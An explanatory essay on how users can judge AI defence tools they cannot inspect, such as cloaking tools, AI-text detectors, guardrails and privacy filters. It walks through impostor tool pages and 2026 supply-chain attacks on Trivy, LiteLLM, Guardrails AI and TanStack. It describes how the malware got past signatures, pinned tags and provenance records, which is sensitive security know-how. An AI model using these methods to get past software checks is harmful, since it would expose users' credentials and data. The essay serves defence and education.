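# Whether Users Can Verify AI Defence Tools They Cannot Inspect

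## What AI defence tools do and what trusting one involves

An AI defence tool is software offered as protection against generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) or against people who misuse it. Illustrators use such tools to keep image generators from copying their style, and companies use them to stop chatbots from explaining how to commit crimes. Most of these tools contain their own AI model, which most users cannot examine. Users instead judge the tool by signs such as the maker's reputation or a badge in an app store. How useful those signs are depends on what the tool does and how it can fail its user.

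### The kinds of tool

A cloak is a small change an artist makes to an image to try to stop AI models from learning from it or imitating it. The best-known program for making cloaks is Glaze, from the University of Chicago. The paper *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a "mimic" downloads as few as 20 pictures by one artist and trains an open image generator a little further on them (fine-tuning). In less than 20 minutes, on a cheap graphics card, the mimic has a model that produces new pictures in that artist's style. With Glaze, the artist picks an image file, sets how strong the change should be, and gets a copy that looks almost the same to a person but that an image generator represents as something in a very different style. The University of Chicago site gives the example of a realist charcoal portrait that registers as an abstract in the manner of Jackson Pollock.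 A mimic who trains a model on such copies should get pictures in the wrong style.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, targets a picture's subject instead of its style. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the artist supplies an image, an intensity and a one-word tag for what the image shows, such as "car". The program then alters the image so that a model trained on enough such images learns to associate cars with four legs and a tail. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator featured in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, runs every piece through Nightshade and then Glaze before posting it, which can take hours per image.

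Detectors judge whether AI made a text, image, recording or video. Pangram, a commercial text detector, splits a submitted text into windows and returns a label and a score for each. Someone still has to decide what those labels mean for the text as a whole. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) ran Pangram on whole books, chapter by chapter, and classed a book as containing substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of its windows, a threshold the researchers chose themselves. Detectors can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of them, mostly by labelling as human an article that Pangram had labelled as AI-written.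 At least one detector was wrong each time, and a user who has only the two labels cannot tell which.

A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and returns "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any categories violated. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and a chatbot that recommends stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. The chatbot's developer installs the guardrail, and the people chatting may never learn that it is there.

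OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, replaces personal data in text, such as the private details in an email, with placeholders. In OpenAI's example, it masks names, an email address, a phone number, a project file number and a product launch date. It can run on the user's computer, so the unmasked text need not leave that computer. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and is not an anonymization tool.

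Some browser extensions monitor how people use chatbots. Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension mainly for private browsing, advertises an "AI protection" feature that checks prompts for personal data and chatbot replies for suspicious links, and warns the user before they submit a prompt or click a link. To get these occasional warnings, the user gives the extension access to every conversation.

AI malware scanners analyse a program file and report on it. Code Insight, which VirusTotal (2023) added to its file-scanning service, returns a plain-language summary of what a piece of code does. For compiled Mac programs, VirusTotal (2025) first reduces the file to an outline short enough for Google's Gemini model to process in one pass, and Gemini then writes the summary. Microsoft's *Project Ire* goes further: it classifies the file as malicious or benign and gives a chain of evidence that links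 each claim to something in the file.

That chain of evidence lets an analyst check a single verdict without knowing anything about the model that produced it. The other tools vary in how easily users can check their output. Anyone can read a masked email and spot a phone number that the filter missed. A detector's label gives its reader much less to check, and a cloaked picture gives even less, because it can look untouched whether or not the cloak protects the artist.

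### Why users cannot inspect the model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, often billions of them. Someone who can read both the weights and the code has white-box access, while someone who can only send inputs and look at the outputs has black-box access. Users of defence tools usually have black-box access or little better, but the reasons differ and leave them in rather different positions.

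Glaze's desktop version runs on the artist's own machine. Its makers describe it as "free for anyone to use, but not open source", and withhold the code to hinder adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that someone designs against one particular defence knowing how it works. The *Glaze* page on Desktop Insights, a commercial service that scans applications, lists among the Mac version's components a piece of PyArmor, a product that scrambles Python code to make it hard to read. Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations* wrongly called Glaze an "open-source tool", which could have led readers to think that outsiders had examined the code. Because the program is on their own machines, artists can still keep the same copy for years, try it on as many images as they like, and watch what it sends over the network.

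**The model runs on someone else's server.** Here the user loses all of that. WebGlaze, the browser version of Glaze, takes an image, a strength setting and an email address, processes the image on a machine in a University of Chicago basement and emails back the result. The makers promise that they delete both images immediately and that not even their own team can see them. That may well be true, but an artist cannot check. A maker can also replace a model on a server at any time. The 2025 newspaper study used version 2 of Pangram, the book study used version 3.3, which came out in May 2026, and by October 2026 a third team was using version 4. Pangram 4 also charges by the word, so *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran it on a subsample of its older web pages and cut each page off at 750 words.

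**The weights are open, but nobody can read them.** Anyone who accepts the licence and gives a name and date of birth can apply to download Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the current version. Downloading it gives them white-box access, so they can run it, test it without limit or retrain it. But the download consists of 12 billion numbers, which would take about 380 years to read at one per second. It contains no written rule such as "block threats of violence". The model's behaviour comes from arithmetic over all those numbers together. Researchers can trace parts of it, but no expert can go through the file and list everything the model will do. Open weights don't imply open training data either. *Add data attribution section for AI transparency*, a contributor's request on Hugging Face, the site that hosts OpenAI's Privacy Filter, pointed out that that model's documentation listed none of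 its training datasets.

A tool can present more than one of these obstacles, as WebGlaze does by being both closed and remote. Open weights help only the person who runs the model. For example, Meta also offers Llama Guard 4 through an online service, whose customers have to trust the provider about which model answered.

### Trust, trustworthiness and verification

To trust a tool is to rely on it, and a tool is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Users can trust a tool that is not trustworthy, as happened with Urban VPN Proxy. The extension had more than 6 million users on Chrome, an average rating of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews, and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after a review. Koi, a security firm that sells monitoring of browser extensions, analysed the code and found that since version 5.5.0, released on July 9, 2025, the extension had been copying users' prompts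 and the replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to the company's servers. Turning off the extension's warnings did not stop the copying. People can also distrust a tool that deserves their trust. An artist might reject a sound tool because she suspects its makers, then post her work with no protection.

Verifying a claim about a tool means having evidence for it that does not depend on the maker's word. Glaze's makers state that the desktop version needs no network once installed. An artist who disconnects her computer and still gets a cloaked image has verified this, but not what the program sends once she reconnects. Outsiders can run larger tests, even with only black-box access. The web-content researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from a period in which they expected almost no machine-written text, and it flagged 2. This is evidence, independent of the company's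 own claims, that this version has a low rate of false alarms on pages like those.

Urban VPN had 58,000 reviews, and there is no evidence that they came from its maker. Reviewers could see whether the extension connected and whether it was fast, but not where their conversations went. To call a tool trustworthy is to make several claims at once, and each needs evidence that bears on it.

### Four claims in one download

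Suppose an illustrator searches for Glaze, downloads it to her Mac and cloaks her portfolio. She is relying on four claims:

- **Authenticity:** the tool comes from the maker it names.
- **Integrity:** the tool she runs is the one its maker meant to release.
- **Harmlessness:** the tool does nothing against her interests, such as copying private data.
- **Effectiveness:** the tool gives the protection it claims, at the error rates it claims.

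Only authenticity would fail if a stranger wrote a decent cloak and released it under the university's name. The illustrator would have a harmless program that works and is unaltered since its release, but every paper and test she had read about Glaze would concern a different program. Impostors are usually more harmful than this. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that reproduced the original's description and installed software for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

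When first installed, Nightshade downloads model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. If someone there replaced one with an older file that worked just as well, integrity would be lost because the illustrator would be running something Nightshade's makers did not intend. The illustrator would be unharmed, but only by luck, since the same person could have substituted a hostile file.

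The usual protection is a hash (or checksum), a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same one. Nightshade compares hashes to make sure, in its makers' words, that the files "are authentic and have not been tampered with". A match shows only that the files have the expected contents, and an impostor who wrote the program would also have chosen the hashes it checks against.

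A digital signature links the file to the holder of a secret key. The maker computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if a different key signed it. According to Desktop Insights, the Mac version of Glaze is signed, but the name on the signature is Sixiong Shan's, not the University of Chicago's. Our illustrator would have to know that someone named Shan is listed first on the Glaze paper, and then decide whether that is enough to show the file came from Glaze's makers.

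Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a tool is harmless. A genuine, unaltered copy of Glaze could cloak her pictures perfectly and also send the originals elsewhere. Its makers say that it sends back no art and contacts their server only to check for updates, and nothing suggests otherwise. But Urban VPN shows that a genuine tool can provide a promised feature and also copy users' data. The publisher itself added the copying, the browsers' ordinary automatic updates delivered it, and the promised warnings did appear.

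Glaze has already fallen short on effectiveness alone, since artists who used its earlier versions had the genuine program and it did them no harm. An early version of WebGlaze tested whether the cloak on each image was strong enough, but its makers later found that the test measured how much of the decoy style appeared in a mimic's output, not how much of the artist's own style remained. Some artists therefore had weaker protection than the test suggested. In June 2024 other researchers published an attack that got through version 1.1, and the University of Chicago team responded with version 2.1. Updating the program does not protect pictures that a mimic has already downloaded.

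The four claims are separate, but evidence about the last two depends on the first two. The illustrator can apply the results of a harmlessness or effectiveness test to her own copy only if she has the same version of the same program that the testers had. The attack of June 2024 was on version 1.1, Desktop Insights scanned version 2.1 for Mac, and the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* page now offers version 2.2 for Windows.

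## Whether the tool comes from the maker it names

The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter is the best-documented case of someone impersonating an AI defence tool. It had almost every sign people use to recognise a reputable download: a familiar name, professional documentation, hundreds of likes and first place on a popularity list.

### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Its name on Hugging Face is "openai/privacy-filter". The part before the slash is the account that owns the page, and the part after it is the model name that account chose. In early May, a page named "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" appeared on the same site. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malicious code there on May 7.

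HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The instructions differed only in telling visitors to download the whole folder and run a file in it, "start.bat" on Windows or "loader.py" on other systems. The loader first printed output that looked like a model in training. It then ran a function named as if it verified a checksum, which instead fetched a command from the internet and ran it out of sight. On Windows, this eventually ran a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Macs and Linux machines, the command failed without an error message.

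The victims had been looking for a way to protect personal data. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it. Victims also had to end their logged-in sessions, because a thief with a stolen cookie can sometimes enter an account without the password or the second login step.

The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list before the site removed it, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the accounts that liked the page, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown for the downloads, but heise online's *Infostealer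 on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also says the attackers probably generated some of them.

Even an honest download count would not show how many people were infected. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file, including requests that ask about a file without fetching it. Only people who downloaded the folder and ran the loader on Windows could be infected. HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people did this, and the download count doesn't help much.

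OpenAI had released the model's weights partly to make privacy tools "easier to inspect, run, adapt, and improve". That openness did not protect the people who downloaded the fake, because inspecting the real model could not show that a different download was safe. Openness may even have helped the fake pass as real, since public documentation is easy to copy and a second "privacy-filter" doesn't look strange on a site where people often post their own versions of open models.

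Inspecting the fake would have worked better. The malicious part was in a short script, not among 1.5 billion weights. A programmer reading the script could have seen that it fetched a command and ran it. But she could not have learned from the script alone what the command would do, because the attacker could replace the command at any time without changing the page.

### Which tools attackers imitate

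Most fakes in this area pose as AI assistants rather than defence tools. *Fake AI, real malware* covers 12 months of cases, from July 2025 to June 2026, handled by Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' computers. Sophos counted 38 incidents that involved AI, 30 of which were software impersonation. The name of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, appeared in 26. In a typical case, someone searched for an AI coding tool, clicked on an advertisement or a manipulated search result, and landed on a site with an address much like the real one. They then copied a command from the site's neat installation guide and ran it. All of these cases come from organisations that pay for monitoring, so they are a poor guide to how often an illustrator working at home will meet a fake.

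In *AI coding tools under fire*, Cohen (2026) counted at least 20 malware campaigns that targeted AI tools between February 2025 and March 2026. Cohen's summary lists code editors, chatbots, AI agents, browser extensions, video generators and business tools as targets. HiddenLayer found six other Hugging Face pages with nearly the same malicious loader as the fake Privacy Filter, all named after general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attacker probably chose the Privacy Filter because it was new and in demand, not because of what it does.

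Fakes of security tools exist, but neither of the two cases below involved a tool against AI. Bukhteyev (2026), in *Impersonation, Click Hijacking, and TDS*, described a large network of lookalike download sites, some for programs security researchers use, such as Ghidra and SpiderFoot. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, summarised another case in which fake security alerts led Android users to install an app called TrustBastion, which stole their login details.

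No report of malware posing as Glaze or Nightshade seems to have been published. This is only mildly reassuring, because the victims would mostly be freelance artists, who rarely have a security company watching their machines and might never work out which download was to blame. The tools are also popular enough to be worth imitating. The title of a news item on the University of Chicago tool, *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024), gives a figure close to the fake Privacy Filter's, though over a longer period, so an artist could not have spotted a fake from a high download count alone.

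### What a publisher's signature establishes

A digital signature is harder to imitate than a description. For Windows software, a maker usually buys a certificate from a company that checks the buyer's identity. The certificate connects the maker's public key to a name, which Windows displays when someone opens the installer. For Foundry's program Mari, the prompt should read "Verified Publisher: The Foundry Visionmongers LTD", according to Foundry's *ID 564662*. An impostor without Foundry's secret key can't make his own installer produce that prompt unless he tricks a certificate company into issuing him a certificate in Foundry's name.

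The user still has to know which name to expect, and any maker can publish that name for free. The signature on the Mac version of Glaze names Sixiong Shan, while the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) lists a Shawn Shan among Nightshade's developers. They appear to be the same person, but an artist who compares the two names has to guess. The makers of GIMP, a free image editor, also had an individual sign their Windows installers, but GIMP's *Corrupt Windows Installer Warnings* (2016) told users that Jernej Simončič creates and signs them, so anyone who saw his name in the prompt could look it up.

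A stranger can also get a valid signature in another name. ITPro's *Hackers are using a ChromeLoader exploit to set up fake companies* reported that attackers may have founded sham companies to obtain certificates for bogus PDF readers. In September 2025 the security firm CyberProof found a wave of signed PDF editors posing as legitimate software. A user who checks only that a signature is valid, not whose it is, has no protection against this.

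A missing signature is weak evidence of a fake. Foundry shipped a version of Mari unsigned, and Windows blocked customers from installing it. The maker of Blazam, a free program, deliberately leaves its web installer unsigned because certificates cost about $400 a year, according to Blazam's *Download* page, which also has instructions for clicking past the Windows warning. That advice is reasonable for Blazam's users, but people who get used to clicking past the warning will be less likely to stop when it appears for malware.

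In the campaign that Check Point calls Yoba, the attacker got around signatures without forging any. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) details the findings, which Check Point published on October 27, 2026. The attacker set up pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for supposed desktop apps called GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus. Each download was a ZIP archive containing a genuine program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic, with a malicious file next to it.

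Windows programs load helper files when they start, and some will accept any file with the right name from their own folder. The genuine program loaded the malware this way. A careful user who checked the program's signature would have found it valid. ITPro's *Hackers are using GitHub to push fake ChatGPT and Claude apps* reports that the malware ran alongside the real app, so the app could also work as expected. The signature covered one file and, as Mynavi News' *ChatGPTやClaudeの偽アプリがGoogle検索上位に、マルウェア配布に悪用* (2026) points out, guaranteed nothing about the others in the same folder.

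Check Point found no sign that anyone had broken into OpenAI or Anthropic. The malware mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and paused while the victims were using them, which made it hard to notice. The same loader could have delivered more harmful malware.

The signed file can come from a company other than the one the attacker is imitating. Sophos' *Donuts and Beagles* examined a fake Claude site whose installer included what appears to be a signed updater for G DATA's antivirus software. Anyone who checked only that file would have seen a security company's genuine signature, even though the package was malicious.

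### What each signal costs to fake

Evidence that a tool comes from the maker it names is stronger the harder it is for an impostor to fake. An impostor can easily copy a name and a description. On Hugging Face, only the account name before the slash is unique to one account, and it helps only users who know the maker's account name, such as "openai" for OpenAI.

Likes, stars and reviews take a little more effort to fake. The person behind the fake Privacy Filter needed several hundred accounts, and didn't bother to make their names look natural. Sophos found an extension in the Chrome Web Store impersonating Perplexity, an AI search company. It had a rating of 4.7 stars from 67 reviews and about 10,000 users. Four Sophos customers had installed the extension, which intercepted their searches and sent out data about their browsing. Sophos did not establish who wrote the reviews. Some may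 have been sincere, since a user who got search results would have had little reason to suspect that the results had passed through a stranger's server.

Looking for a second opinion doesn't always help, because it may come from the same attackers. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* describes a campaign in which the same attackers promoted fake trading and gambling tools through inflated GitHub activity, software reviews, YouTube tutorials and favourable comments on VirusTotal, the file-scanning service.

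Downloads are even easier to inflate. Spread over 18 hours, 244,000 downloads come to just under four requests a second, which a script can easily make. Hugging Face makes this harder for datasets by counting everything one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. An address could then add at most about 12 downloads an hour, so the attacker would have needed more than 1,100 addresses to reach the same total. That is possible, but it costs more than running a simple script. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes logs that help separate real downloads from other requests, but they are available only to publishers on an expensive plan and only for their own models, so a visitor deciding whether to trust a page sees just the raw total.

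Attackers can buy a place at the top of search results. TechRadar's *Infostealers are being disguised as Claude Code* reports that the security company Kaspersky found people searching for "Claude Code download" could get a malicious advertisement at the top of the page. Ranking high in the unpaid results takes more effort. TechRadar's *A new cybercrime campaign uses fake AI apps with real-sounding names* explains that criminals buy hundreds or thousands of articles and posts that link to their page to make it look popular to Google, and that AI has made such articles much cheaper to write. Yoba's operator did not manipulate GitHub stars, but some of the fake projects still appeared among Google's top results.

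An app store has to accept an extension before listing it, but the fake Perplexity extension was accepted. A badge like Urban VPN's is harder to obtain because Google reviews the extension first, but a review of the extension's behaviour may not establish whether the company in its name made it. Signatures vary more in how difficult they are to obtain. An attacker can get a certificate in their own name or a sham company's with some money and paperwork, but would need OpenAI's secret key to sign new malware in OpenAI's name. Copying a program that OpenAI has already signed, as Yoba's operator did, requires none of these.

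The hardest signal to fake is a link from the maker's own site to the tool, because an impostor would have to break into that site to add it. Anyone can add a link in the other direction. The fake Privacy Filter page linked to a real OpenAI document, and some of Bukhteyev's lookalike sites referred to the real projects. But normally only OpenAI can publish a link on its announcement page, which led to the right model on Hugging Face and GitHub, so a reader who started there would never have seen "Open-OSS". Since July 2026, customers of Amazon's cloud service have also been able to get the model from its catalogue, according to AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026), but they then rely on Amazon to have fetched the right one.

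A page on the maker's own site may still come from a stranger if the site lets users publish there. Sophos saw attackers move from fake download sites to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT site. Links from an established account elsewhere are weaker evidence, because someone may have stolen the account. According to Help Net Security's *Fake ChatGPT and Claude installers on GitHub are dropping Deno RAT malware* (2026), attackers used hijacked YouTube channels to send viewers to fake installers, with videos that collected more than 50,000 views.

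The user also has to find the maker's site. If she uses a search engine, she is relying on search rank again, and a lookalike site can have a convincing download page. It is safer to get the address from a source an impostor is unlikely to have reached, such as the maker's published research or an established newspaper's coverage. This is fairly easy for Glaze, which has a research paper with named authors at a well-known university. Its download page is on the university's domain and also leads to Nightshade and WebGlaze. An artist who starts from that page and downloads the installer directly will get the makers' program, unless an intruder has tampered with it there.

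## Whether the genuine tool was altered before it reached the user

An artist who downloads Glaze from the University of Chicago's own page avoids the fakes, but someone could still have altered the program before it reached that page. In 2026 attackers did this to several widely used security and AI tools, whose users had downloaded them from the official sources.

### Where someone can alter a tool

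Developers keep a program's source code in a repository, a shared folder that records every change. Most programs also use packages written by other people (dependencies), and these have dependencies of their own. To make something users can run, a build server fetches the source and the dependencies, compiles them into instructions for a processor if necessary, and packs the result into a file. Many projects automate this work, along with tests and security scans, in a series of steps called a pipeline. The pipeline or a developer then uploads the file to a place where users can download it, such as PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Updates go through the same steps and often install themselves.

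A tool with its own AI model also needs weights. The maker gathers training data, trains the model and publishes the weights. A volunteer may then convert them into a smaller file that runs on a home computer.

An attacker could slip code into the source or a dependency, add it during the build, use a stolen password to upload an altered file, poison the training data or tamper with the converted weights. Outsiders are most likely to notice a change to the source, because a public repository shows each change with its author and date. Few people open the finished package to check whether it matches the source.

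### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Makers of AI tools run it in their pipelines, though it isn't an AI tool itself. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates an attack on Trivy to late February 2026, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in its pipeline and extracted an access token, which works like a password. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced credentials, but missed some.

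On March 19 the attackers used what was left to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and to change the code behind old versions of trivy-action, the add-on through which many pipelines run the scanner. Pipelines usually request an add-on by its version tag, a label that points to one snapshot of the code. Whoever controls the repository can move a tag to a different snapshot. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to snapshots containing their own script. A pipeline that had requested one of those versions for years now ran the attackers' script without any change to its settings.

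Lines 4 to 105 of the 204-line script collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Lines 106 to 204 ran the normal scan, so users got the report they expected. *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), an independent timeline from ramimac.me, reports that the attackers altered version 0.69.4 of the scanner itself by fetching malicious source files from a server with an address resembling Aqua Security's and injecting them during the build.

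Aqua Security's team removed the malicious files after about three hours, but on March 22 the attackers published two more infected versions on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software packages called images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had fetched certain Trivy images between March 19 and March 23, including anyone who had asked for the latest one. The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a group known for attacking badly configured cloud systems. Aqua Security thinks the label could be a false flag, but finds the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's.

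LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to send requests to AI models from many companies, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind it, give their account of what went wrong in *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use. All of the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read those passwords during a security scan.

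On March 24, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and these stole credentials too. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the source repository was never compromised, so a user who carefully read the source would have found nothing wrong. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about 40 minutes by LiteLLM's count, although LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours that day to check their version. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because another program had installed it as a dependency.

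FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, describes what followed in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). On LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed a discussion of the attack and hundreds of bots flooded it. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts. If so, a user who asked the maker for confirmation would have been asking the attackers.

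### Why attackers want defence tools

In May the campaign reached an AI defence tool, the Python package Guardrails AI. According to the maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI on May 11, and security researchers identified it within about two hours. Gurucul, a security company that summarised the maintainers' longer account, reports that the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token. Google's open-source security team, in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), attributes the release to a TeamPCP worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect every other package it can reach.

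The maintainers reported no evidence that user data had left through their own systems. That is weak reassurance, because malware of this type normally sends stolen data to the attacker's server. They also gave safer guidance, telling anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the computer as potentially compromised and replace its credentials.

An attacker who compromises a defence tool can gain access to a lot, because the tool has to see what it protects. A guardrail reads every prompt, a privacy filter receives the personal data its user most wants to hide, and Glaze opens pictures that are not yet cloaked. A scanner in a pipeline often runs in the same environment as the passwords for publishing software, as Trivy did at LiteLLM. A security team might investigate an ordinary program that began reading every file in a project, but it would expect a scanner to do so.

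People also have good reasons to update defence tools quickly. A published attack defeated Glaze 1.1, so its users needed version 2.1. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of LiteLLM's dependencies, so that others have time to find problems. A delay of a few days would have protected people from the malicious LiteLLM and Guardrails AI releases, and would do an artist little harm. It is riskier with a malware scanner, which has to recognise this week's malware. A delay would also not have protected the pipelines that used Trivy's old tags, since they received malicious code without updating anything.

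### What a hash or a signature would have caught

A matching hash shows only that a file has the expected contents, but checking this would have protected pipelines from the moved Trivy tags. GitHub identifies each snapshot of the code by a hash of its contents and history, and a pipeline can request a snapshot by its hash instead of by a tag, which is known as pinning. The attackers could move a tag to different code, but they couldn't change the code that a hash identifies. Aqua Security now recommends pinning.

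Pinning keeps a version in place even if it is malicious, so a developer who pinned one of the poisoned snapshots on the evening of March 19 would have kept the malware. GitHub's page displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the poisoned tags, and Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the tags after moving them. Its statement gives two explanations for why one tag escaped. The first is that GitHub's protection for immutable releases saved it, and the second is that the attackers had no use for it because it already pointed to the snapshot they were building on. The escape is therefore poor evidence that the protection works.

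The user also needs a hash from a source the attacker has not compromised, because an intruder who can replace a download can usually replace a hash on the same page. After its own incident, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code in its repository, searched them for signs of the malware, and published their hashes. Veria Labs, an outside security firm, reviewed the findings. These hashes are better evidence that a file is clean than hashes the pipeline generated at release, because someone had examined the files.

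A signature helps most when the maker's secret key is kept where an intruder is unlikely to find it. A thief with only LiteLLM's PyPI password could have uploaded a file but couldn't have signed it with a key kept elsewhere, so a user who insisted on a signature would have rejected it. If the key sits in the same environment as the password, the thief gets both. According to Aqua Security, the people who attacked Trivy tried to plant code in its repositories to steal signing keys as well.

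LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the attack. Users check them with a public key, which LiteLLM recommends fetching from a fixed snapshot of its repository rather than a tag, for the same reason that pipelines should pin Trivy. However, the malicious versions came through PyPI, and the attack had not affected people running the official Docker image. For PyPI, LiteLLM is moving to temporary credentials, so there will be less for a thief to steal.

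### A valid record on a malicious package

A provenance record states which source and which build process produced a file. The build platform gives each job a temporary identity token, which a signing service exchanges for a certificate naming the repository and the pipeline. The user's software checks the signature and compares the names with those it expects. An attacker who uploads a file from their own computer, as apparently happened with LiteLLM, can't produce a record naming the project's real pipeline. A registry or installer that required such a record should have rejected the file.

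On May 11, the day of the Guardrails AI release, the same worm got around this check when it compromised TanStack, a family of free packages for building web applications. The packages are distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. SLSA (2026), the project that sets standards for provenance records, confirms that each version carried a cryptographically valid one.

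The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran the proposed code with the privileges of the trusted repository, without anyone having to accept the change. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different jobs share to save time. When TanStack's real release job next ran, it loaded the planted files, which searched the computer's memory for the job's identity token and used it to publish the malicious packages.

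The provenance records correctly named GitHub's build machines, TanStack's repository and its release pipeline, so a user who checked all three would have found what she expected. The only visible oddity was that GitHub recorded both jobs as failed, even though they had produced packages. SLSA argues that an alarm for this would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard software for verifying provenance does not check whether a job failed.

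Several reports said that the packages met Level 3 of SLSA's build standard, which SLSA disputes. Level 2, which npm's records meet, ties a package to its repository and build system. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another will use, and to keep signing keys out of a build's reach. SLSA has an interest in blaming the platform instead of the standard, but it is right here, because the attack relied on both planting files in a shared cache and reaching signing keys. SLSA also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain a valid record. Level 3 makes that control harder to gain, but it doesn't protect against a malicious change that the maintainers accept into the source.

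### Public logs and independent rebuilds

Unlike these checks, a public log of releases deals with the problem of an altered copy sent to only one user. An attacker who controls a download site could give one journalist an altered privacy filter, show her a matching hash, and give everyone else the normal version. If he also has the maker's signing key, her copy will have a valid signature, and nobody else will see the file.

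A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to. The operator regularly publishes a short hash of all the entries so far, and other people keep copies of the hash. If the operator removes or changes an entry, new hashes will be inconsistent with the old ones. When the user's software accepts only files whose signatures are in the log, the attacker has to log the altered version meant for the journalist, where the tool's maker can see it.

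The log shows that a release was public and roughly when it appeared, but a malicious release can also have a valid entry, so someone still has to check the entries. npm puts its provenance records in a log of this kind, and the malicious TanStack packages still reached users. A maker who monitors the log for releases it did not make would at least learn of them quickly.

Outsiders can check the build itself if it is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If several people rebuild the tool on their own machines and all get the file the maker published, then nothing was added during the maker's build, unless the same thing was added to all of their builds. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild of a TanStack package would not have matched the poisoned one. The same should be true of Trivy 0.69.4, provided the rebuild skipped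 the step that fetched the malicious files.

Many projects don't have reproducible builds, because ordinary builds include details such as the time of day or the name of a folder on the developer's computer. Rebuilding also requires the source code, which Glaze's makers keep private, so no outsider can check the Glaze installer this way. Artists have to rely on the signature and the university's download page. Users of server-based tools, such as WebGlaze or Pangram, don't receive a program file to compare. Remote attestation, in which special hardware signs a statement about which program it is running, is meant for that situation.

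### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A program may contain code that is not in its source, even if everyone can read the source and everyone's rebuild matches. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

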